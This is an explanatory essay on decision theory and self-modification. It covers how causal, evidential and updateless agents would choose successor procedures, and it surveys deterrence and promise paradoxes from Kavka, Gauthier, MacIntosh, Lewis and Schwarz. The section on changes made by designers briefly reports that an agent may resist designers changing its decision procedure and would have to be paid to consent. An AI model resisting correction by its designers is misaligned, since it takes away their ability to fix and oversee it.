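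Theodora would behave in exactly this way if, each time she woke, she ran three simulations of Dorothea, then followed the majority with probability 5/6 and did the opposite otherwise. There would then be six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so Dorothea assigns probability 6/7 to being simulated. Three policies are then ratifiable for her. Cooperating about 88% of the time is the best policy available, worth about 2.19 on average. Never cooperating is worth about 2.08, and cooperating about 36% of the time is the worst policy available, worth about 1.68. A causal agent with the modified beliefs can therefore settle on the best policy, but isn't guaranteed to.

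In some problems no beliefs of this kind will work. The environment's response may be discontinuous, as it is with Nozick's predictor, who leaves the box empty for anyone who decides by tossing a coin. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that if discontinuous responses are allowed, there is a problem whose only ex ante optimal policy isn't ratifiable under any reasonable beliefs about location. To have reasonable beliefs, an agent must give no probability to being in situations that can't arise. If an exact copy of it might exist, it must also give some probability to being that copy, and must think that choosing an act makes the copy more likely to choose it. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer also assume that the parts of the world that respond to the agent randomise independently each time they act, and show that this assumption can't be dropped either. If the agent can't randomise, it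 may have no ratifiable policy at all.

A causal agent would also not necessarily pick their benchmark for itself. If the predictor bases its prediction on the agent's genes, a causal agent that plans in advance at any time after its birth still plans to two-box, leaving aside any doubts about whether it is a simulation.

For a causal agent at 7am, it matters why its beliefs change. If evidence persuades it that it may be a simulation, it will approve code that one-boxes against the early predictor. But it wouldn't install that belief in a successor just for the belief's effects. By its present beliefs, a successor that thought it might be a simulation would give up $1,000 with each early predictor, and the agent already rejects LDT because of the same loss.

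### Changes made by designers

Designers can install a new procedure without waiting for the agent to approve it. Soares and Fallenstein consider whether designers could instead leave the agent to fix its own decision theory, since choosing a procedure is itself a decision problem and an intelligent agent has reasons to improve. They answer that such an agent has incentives to get better at hitting its current optimization target, but by default has no incentive to change that target.

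The agent may also resist, and to get its consent a designer would have to pay it as much as it values staying as it is. An offer of $1,001 per early-scanned problem makes switching to LDT the better option according to causal decision theory. If the early predictors foresee the deal, the agent earns an average of $979,000 more from each of them, not counting the payment. The new LDT agent does not want to change back, so with the payment the step meets all three standards. In retro blackmail, the compensation might have to be as large as $50 million, which few designers could offer.

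### Which procedure judges the change?

All these verdicts come from the procedure in force at each step. An agent might doubt that this is the right procedure to use, but it would need some procedure for choosing another, and then a procedure for choosing that procedure. Economists met a similar regress when they tried to model people for whom working out the best option takes effort. *How to Decide How to Decide How to* (Lipman, 1991) starts from an apparent inconsistency in such models. In them, people may choose imperfect actions because thinking takes effort, yet they choose the best way of thinking, which should also take effort to find.

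In Lipman's example, an agent can take either $100 or an amount given by a formula. The formula might give nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it isn't. He knows the formula but not the answer, so he might try a calculator. He may not know whether the calculator can handle the problem, so he might buy a book of algorithms, but he may be uncertain about the book too.

Lipman builds the agent's options in levels. Level 0 contains only the actions. Level 1 adds procedures for reducing the agent's uncertainty about those actions. Level 2 adds procedures for reducing his uncertainty about the options in level 1, and so on. The regress ends if the levels reach a fixed point, a set of options that already includes every way of learning about the options in it.

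The finite levels don't generally reach a fixed point. Consider a procedure that makes a calculation about level 0, then one about level 1, and so on without end. It belongs to no finite level, so it becomes available only after all of them. Lipman therefore continues the sequence through the transfinite ordinals, which extend counting beyond the whole numbers. He proves that the sequence reaches a fixed point if there is some limit, possibly an infinite one, on how many aspects of the agent's uncertainty a single calculation can resolve. If every function of the agent's uncertainty counted as a calculation he could perform, no fixed point would exist, because there would always be more calculations than the model of his uncertainty could cover.

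The modeller, not the agent, works through these levels to find a complete description of what the agent thinks he can do. Lipman then sees no alternative to assuming that the agent picks the option he perceives as best. The proof shows that a fixed point exists, but not how to construct it. It also takes the agent's perceptions as given, and they may be badly wrong. No procedure can resolve the uncertainty about itself, so the agent always has some doubts left.

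Lipman's result makes it reasonable for an agent that is changing its decision theory to stop the regress at what it judges best by its current standards. The result doesn't help the agent decide whether those standards are good, because Lipman assumes that the agent already has a ranking of all its options, including the procedures. CDT and LDT disagree about that ranking, so a causal agent and an LDT agent could each reach a fixed point and still disagree about Newcomb's problem.

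### Is an imperfect start good enough?

If the agent's current procedure determines which one it adopts next, the result depends heavily on where the agent starts, unless an imperfect procedure can be relied on to choose a good successor. Researchers disagree about how much this should worry a designer. Some find it unsatisfying to rely on son-of-X, the successor that a procedure X would choose, whatever X may be. Even a designer who understands X must work out what it would choose before she can tell how the successor will behave, and she will probably understand the successor less well than X. Relying on son-of-X is also poorly motivated, since anyone with a good reason to want that successor could probably describe it directly.

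Others reply that replacing oneself is just one more decision. If designers trust X's decisions, they should trust this one, and if they don't, they have a problem whether or not X replaces itself. On this view, son-of-X may be awkward to think about, but that doesn't make X a bad thing to build. A poor decision theory would do some harm in the short term, but people who build AI systems may have more urgent problems to solve.

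CDT is a difficult case for this reply because its flaw lasts beyond the short term. When a causal agent changes its decision theory, its successor still loses against predictors that made their predictions before the change, and it has no wish to fix this. A designer who believes CDT is correct won't see this as an error. But a designer who thinks CDT is only a good enough starting point should expect the agent to keep CDT's treatment of the past unless she changes it herself.

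One explicit proposal for a staged transition, similar to what abramdemski wants for Sandy, is for agents whose computing power grows over time. The agent starts with a small, fixed budget of computation and an ordinary decision rule, which could be EDT. It uses these to choose a program, considering only the mathematical facts it can work out within the budget. Later, with more resources, it runs that program, which determines how it responds to the results of harder calculations. The later agent is a son-of-X because the earlier one chose its program. It is also updateless about mathematics, because the earlier agent set its policy before learning those results.

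It is hard to decide how large the initial budget should be. If it is too small, the agent's estimates of mathematical facts will be so rough that it may choose a terrible program. If it is too large, the agent will learn facts that it would have done better to ignore, and it may lose out in bargaining with agents that committed earlier. When several groups are building agents, each has a reason to give its own agent less time than would otherwise be best, so that its agent commits first and the others have to take that commitment into account. One suggestion is to leave the budget as an adjustable parameter and try to prove that, if it is high enough, the agent does well on sufficiently distant problems. This would let researchers study how the agent would behave if the right budget were known, though it wouldn't tell them what that budget is.

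## An evidential decision theorist chooses its successor

An evidential agent avoids the main loss that a causal agent suffers when it rewrites itself. Suppose an EDT agent chooses new code at 7am and then faces both the early and the late predictor. If it learned that it had written code that one-boxes, it would be 99% sure that each predictor had foreseen this, even the early one, which scanned it at 6am. So it writes code that one-boxes with both, and it earns as much on average as an LDT agent.

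An evidential decision theorist still has a reason to replace itself before counterfactual mugging, because it would refuse to pay after seeing heads. Learning can also break a deal between agents who merely think alike. Suppose Alice and Bob each have an even chance of becoming powerful, and beforehand both expect to gain if whoever alone becomes powerful helps the other. Once Alice learns that she alone is powerful, she has nothing left to gain from the deal, so EDT gives her no reason to keep it.

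An updateless successor would pay the mugger and keep the deal. UDT can be seen as EDT applied to whole policies, as *Coherent Care* notes, so it seems the obvious successor for an EDT agent. A commenter on *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* reaches the same conclusion for any agent that expects its later self to act against its present preferences, but that would rather not fix a policy yet because its later self will have more computing power. In *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?*, however, Finnveden argues that an EDT agent would choose a different kind of successor, called son-of-EDT.

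### Where the two calculations part

In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, Alice might cooperate because she and Bob think alike, which makes her cooperation evidence that he will cooperate too. She might also cooperate because Bob is predicting her and will respond to what he infers. Finnveden wants to study only the first reason, so he makes a "no prediction" assumption. Take anything Bob could observe, other than his own choice and its effects, and call it O. For any two acts X and Y open to Alice, her prior must satisfy

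p(O | X) = p(O | Y).

So Bob can't learn what Alice does from anything he sees. Another assumption is that agents' choices correlate only because the agents may be following similar algorithms. These assumptions exclude Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging, where a predictor responds to the agent. The argument therefore doesn't show that an EDT agent would want a successor that refuses to pay the mugger.

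In his main example, Alice and Bob each deploy a successor, and each successor can then pay $1 to send the other $10. Alice and Bob can each choose a model that always defects or one that follows updateless EDT. The updateless model uses its parent's prior to calculate how much the parent should expect if the model cooperates and if it defects, then does whichever is better.

Alice is almost certain that two updateless successors would act alike. She thinks there is a 50% chance that Bob will deploy one. She also believes that her choice of successor is no evidence about which successor Bob deploys or what it does.

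If Alice deploys the updateless agent, it will cooperate. An updateless counterpart would almost certainly make the same choice as the agent, so the agent values cooperating at about −$1 + 0.5 × $10 = $4 and defecting at about $0.

Alice can follow this reasoning and conclude that Bob's successor will cooperate if it is updateless. She therefore expects to receive about $5 whatever she deploys. The updateless agent would spend $1 of that and leave her with $4, while the defector would leave her with $5, so she deploys the defector.

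| Who is calculating | Value if Alice's successor cooperates | Value if it defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice, choosing a successor | $4 | $5 |
| The updateless successor, choosing an act | $4 | $0 |

The two calculations use the same prior and goals. They give the same result for cooperation but different results for defection, because they condition on different events. The successor conditions on an updateless agent like itself defecting, which is strong evidence about Bob's updateless agent. Alice conditions on deploying a machine that always defects, which is no evidence about Bob's side.

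Alice would choose differently if each side could see which successor the other had deployed. Finnveden notes that the updateless agent would then be much better for her than the defector. This is why the example needs the "no prediction" assumption.

The step meets the standard of approval by the current procedure, but how well it performs depends on what one holds fixed. If Bob is held fixed, the defector earns Alice $1 more. But if Bob reasons as she does, both deploy defectors and get nothing, while two updateless successors would have earned $9 each. Two agents that kept ordinary EDT and played the game themselves would also have earned $9 each, if they knew their later choices were sure to match. Being able to choose successors can therefore leave two EDT agents worse off.

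Alice would choose differently if her choice were correlated with Bob's. Suppose she estimates that deploying the updateless agent raises by d the probability that Bob deploys one. The updateless agent is then worth 10d − 1 dollars more to her than the defector, so she deploys it whenever d is above 0.1.

### Whose correlations the successor uses

Finnveden expects this to hold generally. An EDT agent wants its successor to help the agents that the parent was correlated with when it chose the successor. If the successor is correlated with a new agent, the parent sees no benefit in the successor helping that agent.

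The parent still wants its successor to use new information, though. Suppose Alice chooses a successor, which then reads that Bob used to be a lumberjack. If the successor were an ordinary EDT agent, its estimate of its influence on Bob would differ from Alice's in three ways. It would take account of the news about Bob, treat Alice's choice as settled, and consider what its own choice is evidence for instead of what Alice's was. Son-of-EDT would make only the first change, asking how strongly Alice's choice of successor was correlated with Bob's behaviour, given what it now knows about Bob.

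A game with symmetrical beliefs shows why the parent would pay for such information. Alice and Bob can each pay $1 to send the other $3, and each can press a button that gives evidence about how alike they are. If the button shows "true", each agent's payment raises the probability of the other's by 0.5, so paying is worth 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50. If it shows "false", the increase is only 0.1 and paying loses $0.70. If the two results are equally likely, paying without pressing the button loses $0.10 on average, while pressing it and paying only on "true" gains an average of $0.25 before the cost of the button. Both agents will therefore press it if it costs less than $0.25.

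One piece of information would ruin the arrangement. If the successor takes as given what Alice chose, then nobody's choice can be evidence about hers any more, and everyone's apparent influence on her falls to zero. Finnveden thinks the successor can safely use anything that isn't an effect of the parent's own act, and he has a short proof that such information doesn't reduce influence on average. Let x and y be two acts open to another agent, Carol, let x′ be Alice's counterpart to x, and let e range over the possible results of an observation by Alice. Carol's expected influence after the observation is

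Σ p(e) [p(x′ | x, e) − p(x′ | y, e)],

where p is Carol's prior. Under the "no prediction" assumption, p(e) equals both p(e | x) and p(e | y), so the sum reduces to p(x′ | x) − p(x′ | y), which was her influence at the start. The observation can show that Carol has more influence or less, but she can't expect it to do either.

It is less clear what would count as such an observation in practice. In the simpler case, Alice knows which algorithms resemble hers but not which one Bob runs, so she can look for ordinary evidence about him. But she might know everything about both algorithms and still be unsure how strongly to correlate them. She would then have to answer a mathematical or philosophical question, and Finnveden expects the usual Bayesian methods to have problems there. Nothing in the world directly shows whether her estimate was right, which makes this successor hard for its parent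 to check. Finnveden also doesn't know exactly what algorithm the successor would run. The successor seems likely to approve of itself, since it keeps referring to the same earlier moment, but nobody can prove this about a procedure that nobody has written down yet.

### When influence runs one way

So far, Alice's influence on Bob has equalled his influence on her. If the two differ, the successor has to know which one matters.

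Finnveden shows how the difference could arise with Alice, Bob and Carol sitting in a circle. Each can pay to send money to the person on the right, but first learns whether that person has paid. Alice has already seen what her right-hand neighbour did, so her own choice tells her little more about it. Her left-hand neighbour hasn't chosen yet and may well reason as she does, so she has considerable influence in that direction. (Someone has to go first, and a randomly chosen starter gets a made-up report. The example also breaks the "no prediction" assumption, as Finnveden points out, and serves only to show that one-sided influence is possible.)

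He then studies a simpler case that takes the one-sided beliefs as given. Alice thinks her act raises by 0.5 the probability that Bob acts the same way. Bob has the same influence on Carol, and Carol on Alice, with no influence in the other direction. Each of them can pay $1 to send $3 to either of the others.

Alice gains by sending money to Carol, the person who can influence her. The matching act for Bob is to send money to Alice, who can influence him. Sending money to Carol is therefore worth 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 to Alice, even though she has no influence on Carol. She would gain nothing by sending money to Bob, whom she can influence, because his matching act would be to send money to Carol, whom he can influence. Everyone in the circle reasons this way, so each person sends money to the one who can influence them.

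Cooperation requires the agents to form a closed circle or an infinite line. In a finite line, the last agent influences nobody and so has no reason to pay. The agent before it then has nothing to gain by paying either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier agent.

Finnveden next adds three buttons that anyone can press for $0.10. Each link in the circle now has an independent 50% chance of carrying complete influence and otherwise carries none. Each button reveals which is the case for one link. The agents commit to a full policy before pressing anything. The comparison below of three policies for Alice includes the price of the button in what she pays.

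| Alice's policy | She expects to pay | She expects to receive because of it | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always send money to Carol | $1.00 | $1.50 | $0.50 |
| Send it only if Alice can influence Bob | $0.60 | $0.75 | $0.15 |
| Send it only if Carol can influence Alice | $0.60 | $1.50 | $0.90 |

Alice does better to check whether Carol can influence her than to check her own influence, even though her own influence is her only reason for paying. If she checks whether Carol can influence her, Bob's matching policy is to check whether Alice can influence him. Whenever she can, he finds this out and pays, so the check halves her spending on Carol without reducing her income. If she checks her own influence instead, Bob's matching policy is to check whether he can influence Carol, and half the time he finds that he can't and sends Alice nothing.

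Son-of-EDT should therefore investigate who could influence its parent, and help those agents. It has no use for evidence about whom its parent could influence, unless that evidence is also relevant to something else it cares about. Finnveden calls this conclusion "quite wild" and says it still puzzles him. The symmetrical game reassures him somewhat, because there the two questions have the same answer and the agents investigate much as common sense would suggest.

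### Must a choice and its enforcement have the same correlations?

The argument against choosing updateless EDT also applies to an agent that already follows it. When an updateless agent acts at noon, it makes a different decision from any it made that morning, and the noon decision may be correlated with different things under the agent's prior. If so, the agent would want in the morning to stop its later self from acting on correlations that its morning decision didn't share, and updateless EDT doesn't tile.

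Defenders of UDT reply that every tiling result needs assumptions, and they suggest one to exclude the counterexample. They would assume that an act has the same correlations as an earlier self-modification that forces it. In the $1/$10 game, Alice's decision to deploy a defector would then be as strong evidence about Bob's successor as a defection by her updateless successor would be. She would expect to gain about nothing by deploying the defector, just as her updateless successor would by defecting, so she would deploy the updateless agent.

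The reply relies on the idea behind fair problems, since an agent ends up with the same policy whether it binds itself to an act in advance or decides on it when the time comes. Demski and colleagues use a very similar condition in one of their theorems about UDT 1.0.

The assumption is stronger than fairness in the ordinary sense. Alice's game is fair in that sense, because the payments depend only on what the successors do, not on how they think. It also passes the test in *Coherent Care*, which allows a decision problem to depend on what a procedure would output but not on its source code. Alice's two calculations differ because of what she believes her choice is evidence for, and a rule about payoffs doesn't constrain that.

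Equal correlations are most plausible when the same program makes both choices a minute apart, for the same reasons. They are much less plausible when the successor has changed a great deal. Suppose a person decides whether to program an AI system to take some action, and a far more capable successor decides whether to take it a thousand years later. The person's decision is probably correlated mostly with those of other humans and other evolved species, and the successor's with those of other advanced AI systems.

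*Implications of evidential cooperation in large worlds*, a companion to Finnveden's essay, somewhat supports this guess. It discusses the proposal that agents should help distant strangers whose decisions resemble their own. It suggests that human decisions are weaker evidence about what distant AI systems with unintended values will do than about what evolved aliens will do, because the AI systems' minds and circumstances probably differ more from ours. The essay describes these judgements as uncertain, and they rest on intuition.

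The difference might matter less if agents are correlated mainly with those who share their values, which DiGiovanni (2025) calls plausible in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*. A parent and successor with the same values would then both be correlated mostly with agents they already wanted to help. Neither would have much reason to make sacrifices for a stranger like Bob, so they would disagree less.

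For a single game, the reply doesn't require exact equality. Suppose the successor's correlation with its counterpart is almost perfect, while the parent's is only 0.3. Both would pay $1 to send $10, because even 0.3 × $10 is more than $1. But the parent wouldn't pay $1 to send $3, because 0.3 × $3 is $0.90, while the successor would. A theorem that covers every possible payoff therefore needs an assumption strong enough to rule out such a gap.

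Some critics of the assumption accept that it would defeat the counterexample and make the theory neater, but they wouldn't rely on it in practice. Its defenders see such theorems as sanity checks. They think UDT should tile in the simple cases where the assumption holds, and should at least choose its successor sensibly where the assumption fails. Alice's choice of a defector is arguably sensible, since she believes that a cooperative successor would cost her $1 and bring her nothing.

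## A deterrent threat the agent will later want to drop

Alice disagreed with her successor because their choices were evidence for different things. An agent can also come into conflict with its later self when their choices are evidence for the same things. It may benefit from becoming someone who would carry out a threat, and then find, if the threat fails, that carrying it out would only do harm. Philosophers writing about nuclear deterrence in the 1970s and 1980s asked whether carrying out the threat would then be rational because it had been rational to become someone who would do so.

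### The deterrence dilemma

Kavka's *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978) describes a defender who sincerely intends to retaliate if a wrongdoer commits some offence. The intention may prevent the offence, even though acting on it could be wrong. Kavka was mainly interested in whether such an intention is evil, while MacIntosh's *Preference-Revision and the Paradoxes of Instrumental Rationality* (1992) gives a version about rationality. The agent is a nuclear power that wants as little harm as possible, whoever suffers it. An enemy will attack unless the agent really intends to retaliate and would do so. After an all-out attack there will be nobody left to deter, so retaliating would only add to the harm.

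In this example, with figures adapted from MacIntosh's, an attack causes 50 units of harm and retaliation causes another 50. The enemy is certain to attack an agent that would not retaliate, but has only a 1% chance of attacking one that would.

| What the agent would do after an attack | Chance of attack | Harm if the enemy attacks | Expected harm beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retaliate | 1% | 100 | 1 |
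| Hold back | 100% | 50 | 50 |

Forming the intention to retaliate cuts the expected harm from 50 to 1. With these figures, it would be worth forming as long as it brought the chance of attack below one half. The agent's current procedure therefore approves of forming the intention, and agents that form it do much better on average. But once the enemy attacks, retaliating raises the harm from 50 to 100. If the agent still wants as little harm as possible at that point, it will want to drop the intention, so the step fails the standard of approval by the new procedure.

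Lewis (1984), in *Devil's bargains and the real world*, points out that the dilemma disappears if the agent can bluff, leave the enemy guessing or make retaliation automatic, or if retaliating would do some good. He thought the philosophers' case had nothing to do with the deterrence the United States actually practised. An agent that can rewrite itself can always make retaliation automatic by installing code that retaliates. This solves the deterrence problem, but it leaves open whether the agent has acquired a better way of deciding or only a useful defect.

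### Gauthier on promises and threats

Gauthier (1984) argued that if it was rational to form a deterrent intention, it is rational to act on it. Dworkin (1985), in *Nuclear Intentions*, agreed that carrying out a legitimate threat needs no separate justification.

The best case for this approach involves promises. In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) imagines two farmers whose crops ripen a week apart. The first farmer wants help with his harvest and could return the favour a week later. But he is about to sell his farm and move to Florida, so he has no reputation to protect, and he doesn't care about his neighbour. The neighbour is a good judge of sincerity and will help only if he expects help in return. If the first farmer always does what will have the best consequences from then on, he knows he won't return the favour, so he can't sincerely promise to, and he harvests alone.

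Gauthier concludes that this way of deliberating defeats its own aim. He proposes to judge a way of deliberating by all its effects, including the acts it makes possible, such as a sincere promise. On his view, an act is rational if a rational way of deliberating leads to it.

Gauthier applies this to Kavka's toxin puzzle. A billionaire will pay you $1 million if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow that will make you ill for a day. You will have the money, or not, before the time comes to drink, so drinking then seems pointless. But if you know you won't drink, you can't intend to. Gauthier thinks you should drink. You would surely let someone tie you to a couch overnight, with a tube in your mouth and a time lock on the toxin, if that would convince the billionaire. Deciding to drink and then drinking gets you the same million without the unpleasant night.

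By 1994, however, Gauthier no longer thought that the argument covered deterrence. On his revised view, an agent should keep a commitment only if its life will then go at least as well as it would have gone had it never made the commitment. The farmer passes this test because harvesting together is better than harvesting alone. The toxin drinker passes too. The nuclear power fails because retaliating leads to 100 units of harm, and without the threat there would have been 50. It can foresee this, so it can't sincerely make the threat.

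The revised test also rules out some useful promises. In another of Gauthier's examples, a farmer can get 5 by harvesting alone, while exchanging help with his neighbour will turn out to be worth 8 to him with probability 0.8 and nothing otherwise. A promise to help whatever happens is therefore worth 6.4 to him on average. But if he is unlucky, keeping it will leave him with 0 when he could have had 5, so under the test he should break it. The neighbour gets 10 if the farmer keeps the promise, 0 if he breaks it, and 9 by refusing to take part. Since the farmer would help only 80% of the time, the promise is worth 8 to the neighbour, who refuses. Both would have done better on average if the farmer could have bound himself to help even when unlucky. An updateless agent could do so, for the same reason that it hands over the money in counterfactual mugging.

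Gauthier can count some of these promises, and some threats, as rational by applying the test to whole policies. A firm may lose money by retaliating against one competitor that cuts prices, but still be better off than if it had never adopted a policy of retaliation. This doesn't help with what he calls apocalyptic threats, where the harm from a single failure would outweigh anything the whole policy could gain. He admits that a rational agent may therefore be unable to make a threat that would have saved it from disaster. He thinks no account of rationality can guarantee that an agent does best as judged from every point in time.

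### Other answers to the dilemma

Parfit accepts that it can be rational to make oneself act irrationally. In his example, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice*, a robber threatens to shoot Moe's children unless Moe opens his safe. Moe expects the robber to kill them all anyway, to stop them describing the robber's car to the police. Moe takes a drug that makes him briefly irrational, then staggers around the room inviting the robber to kill the children he loves. Threats no longer work on him, so the robber's best option is to leave before the police arrive. Taking the drug was rational, even though what Moe does under its influence is still irrational.

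Lewis treats deterrence similarly. He judges forming the intention today and retaliating tomorrow as separate acts, and concludes that the agent should form the intention but not retaliate. He sees no inconsistency in this, though he calls it sad that the right act might cause the wrong one. Gauthier objects that such a theory requires a rational agent to outwit its own rationality, when another account of rationality would make this unnecessary.

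McClennen's resolute agent needs no drug. On his view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, being rational means deliberating in the way that best serves one's concerns, and this can require keeping to a plan that one did well to adopt, even when another act would now be better. A resolute agent can drink the toxin without tying itself to a couch, so it avoids the burden of that precaution. The same reasoning seems to support retaliation, but it is less persuasive there because the toxin drinker has gained a million dollars by being resolute, while an agent whose threat has failed has gained nothing. Many philosophers find it absurd even to drink the toxin, and they will not accept the same argument for retaliation.

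A sophisticated agent plans only what it will later be willing to do, reasoning backwards from its last choice. It sees that it would not retaliate after an attack, so it makes no threat, and the enemy attacks. The agent predicts its own conduct accurately and never has to force itself to follow an earlier plan, but it suffers 50 units of harm when it might have expected only 1. If it can install code that retaliates, however, the code will determine the last choice, so reasoning backwards leads the agent to install it. With a reliable way to rewrite itself, a sophisticated agent can deter the enemy as well as a resolute one does, though it will regard its own retaliation as a mistake if the threat fails.

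### Changing what the agent wants

MacIntosh agrees with Gauthier's earlier conclusion that the agent should retaliate. But he also holds that a rational act must best satisfy the preferences the agent has when it acts. Both can be true if the agent changes its preferences before the enemy decides.

People usually prefer something because it is good in itself, because it has features they already like, or because it will bring about something they already want. MacIntosh adds another reason, that having the preference may itself bring about something they already want. The nuclear power wants to minimise harm, and the best way to do so is to become an agent that wants to minimise harm except after an attack, when it would rather retaliate. In making this change, it maximises in the ordinary way by its old preferences. If the enemy attacks anyway, it maximises in the same way by its new preferences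 when it retaliates.

MacIntosh argues that the agent would keep its new preference after an attack, even though it adopted the preference only to prevent one. The agent had a practical reason to acquire the preference, but it now desires retaliation for its own sake and doesn't regret the change. It might still discover that the enemy would have attacked whatever the agent did, in which case the preference never had a point. MacIntosh therefore has the agent adopt a narrower preference, to retaliate only against attackers that its readiness to retaliate could have deterred.

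Lewis had considered a similar idea in a footnote, where he argued that if an agent implants a desire that doesn't fit with the rest of what it wants, acting on that desire is rational only in a minimal sense. MacIntosh answers that the agent replaces its whole ranking of outcomes, so no conflicting desire remains. Kroon, in *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality*, mentions a stricter view, on which a rational agent can't aim at senseless revenge at all. On that view, being rational takes more than serving whatever aims an agent happens to have.

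The least convincing part of the proposal is MacIntosh's claim that the change happens by itself once the agent sees its predicament, much as people come to believe something when they see good evidence. If people worked this way, they would start wanting to drink the toxin as soon as they heard the billionaire's offer, and the puzzle would be easy. A machine that can edit its own goals wouldn't have this difficulty.

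For such a machine, the proposal meets all three standards if one judges performance before the attack. But the agent doesn't adopt a new decision theory. It gives up part of its original aim and still picks whatever best serves its preferences. Schwarz's suggestion of building agents with pride works the same way, except that a designer supplies the new preference.

### A plan one could choose but not carry out

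Resolute and sophisticated agents differ over how much it matters that a plan looks best in advance. Schwarz's *More on dynamic consistency in CDT* (2021) gives two definitions that make the disagreement more precise. A plan specifies an act for each point at which the agent will have to choose. It is rationally choosable if an agent whose options were whole plans could rationally choose it. It is rationally implementable if, at each point, the agent could rationally choose the act it specifies.

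In the deterrence dilemma, the agent can choose the plan to retaliate but cannot implement it, at least if it keeps its old aims. One possible explanation is that news of the attack arrives between the two choices. No relevant news arrives in Schwarz's case Newcomb Insurance With A Coin, which he adapted from an example by the philosopher Arif Ahmed.

In the first stage, the agent faces a version of Newcomb's problem in which the transparent box is empty. The opaque box holds $100 if the predictor expected the agent to take one box, and nothing otherwise. The agent can take one box, take both, or toss a fair coin to decide. The predictor always foresees which option the agent will choose, but can't foresee how the coin will land. In the second stage, before anyone opens the box, the agent must bet on whether the predictor was right about the number of boxes taken. A bet on "right" wins $25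 or loses $75, and a bet on "wrong" wins $75 or loses $25.

| Plan | Payoff if the predictor expected one box | Payoff if the predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet "right" | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet "wrong" | $75 | $75 |
| Two boxes, bet "right" | $25 | $25 |
| Two boxes, bet "wrong" | $175 | −$25 |
| Coin, bet "right" | $75 on average | −$25 on average |
| Coin, bet "wrong" | $125 on average | $25 on average |

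Suppose a causal agent has to choose a whole plan. If it settles on taking one box and betting "right", it can be sure the predictor expected one box. But then taking two boxes and betting "wrong" would pay $175, more than the $125 from its current plan. If it switches to that plan, it can be sure the predictor expected two boxes, and taking one box and betting "wrong" looks better. The only plan that still looks best once the agent has settled on it is to toss the coin and bet "wrong". Both predictions are then equally likely, and the plan is worth $75.

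The agent might instead make the two choices separately. If it has taken one box, it will bet "right" in the second stage, because the predictor will have foreseen its choice. Knowing this in the first stage, it can settle on one box and expect $125. Taking both boxes would then leave it with $25, since it would still bet "right" and would lose. Taking both boxes and tossing the coin are also stable choices, worth $25 and $75. Schwarz favours a form of CDT that picks the best stable choice, so his agent takes one box and cannot rationally carry out the only plan it could rationally have chosen in advance.

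The agent makes $50 more by choosing one step at a time, so it should turn down an offer to bind its later choice. In the deterrence dilemma, by contrast, binding the later choice saves the agent. Schwarz explains that an agent with control over both choices makes the best of whatever is in the box, but this control makes the box less likely to be full. An agent that chooses one step at a time can firmly intend to take one box, so the predictor fills the box.

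The result depends on the form of CDT. A more permissive version allows any stable choice, so the agent may toss the coin and bet on "wrong" in either setting. An evidential agent has no conflict. It values each of the same six plans by the payoff it would expect on learning that it had adopted that plan. It chooses to take one box and bet on "right", a plan worth $125, and is willing to carry out both parts.

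Ahmed used his original case, without the coin, to attack the usual argument for two-boxing, which says that an agent shouldn't choose an act if it knows another would have paid more. Yet a causal agent that takes one box and bets "right" knows that taking both and betting "wrong" would have paid $50 more, whatever the prediction. In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, an earlier post, Schwarz replies that the agent never controls both acts at once. It should treat its future acts like those of another person, and nobody is irrational for failing to bring about an outcome that depends on someone else's choice. This defence of CDT is consistent, but it gives up the idea that an agent's successive choices should add up to the best plan.

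### Rewards for becoming anything

Parfit's drug illustrates the two-boxer's objection that, with suitable rewards, it can be rational to turn oneself into almost anything. If a powerful being offers millions to anyone who believes that Paris is in Ohio, the belief may be worth acquiring even though it is false. Similarly, it may be rational to adopt a decision theory that is wrong.

Gauthier would deny that the two cases are alike. A belief is meant to be true, and its truth doesn't depend on how anyone reasons. He thinks acts have no comparable standard. In his view, whether an act is rational depends on the deliberation that leads to it, and whether that deliberation is rational depends on how well it serves the agent's aims. This reply mostly restates the disagreement, because a causal theorist will say that acts do have such a standard, which is to have the best effects from now on.

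Some defenders of UDT answer the objection by changing what a decision theory has to do. One can think of a decision theory as an adviser who takes an agent's beliefs, aims and options at a single moment as given and tells it which act is best. One can also think of it as a design for a whole decision procedure. A designer places the procedure in a problem, where it may run in several situations, some of them only hypothetical, and observes what happens. The designer looks for procedures that do well on average across a broad range of problems.

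The two views disagree about a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. Omega always puts money in the small box, but fills the large box only if the agent would leave the small one behind on seeing the large one full. An adviser who arrives when both boxes are full will say to take both. A designer will notice that an agent built to take both never sees the large box full. Likewise, in the deterrence dilemma, the adviser arrives after the attack and recommends holding back, while the designer compares an average harm of 50 with an average of 1.

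The design view rules out some of the rewards that the objection relies on. It doesn't allow problems that depend on an agent's source code, so an agent can't be rewarded for reasoning in alphabetical order. An agent can still be rewarded if its choices happen to follow alphabetical order, which is one reason to test procedures on many problems. The deterrence problem is admissible because the enemy cares only about what the agent would do. The toxin puzzle is admissible if the billionaire pays people he expects to drink the toxin, but not if he pays for the intention itself, regardless of what they would go on to do.

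### Which problems can a procedure face?

A fair test also requires the agent to have accurate beliefs about its situation. The proposed condition, observation calibration, requires the probabilities supplied to the procedure with each observation to match the true probabilities given that observation when that same procedure is used in the problem. The condition doesn't apply to observations that have no chance of occurring.

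The smoking lesion problem fails this test for a causal agent. The agent smokes whether or not it has the lesion, so smoking is not evidence of the lesion among agents like it, and the problem's statistics are false for them. A designer can't put a causal agent into the problem as described, and so can't criticize the agent for its answer. The transparent boxes problem passes because an agent that would take both boxes sees a full large box only in Omega's hypothetical, where the condition doesn't apply. Deterrence also passes, because the enemy does occasionally attack an agent that would retaliate, and the agent then correctly believes that an attack has happened.

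One could instead require accurate beliefs every time anyone consults the procedure, even hypothetically. An agent that sees a full box would then have to allow that it might exist only in Omega's imagination. This condition favors theories that update on their observations, while observation calibration favors UDT. In his work on CDT, Lewis resisted any such restriction because he thought a decision theory should also advise agents who don't fully know themselves. A designer has less reason to care about such agents, since nobody builds one on purpose.

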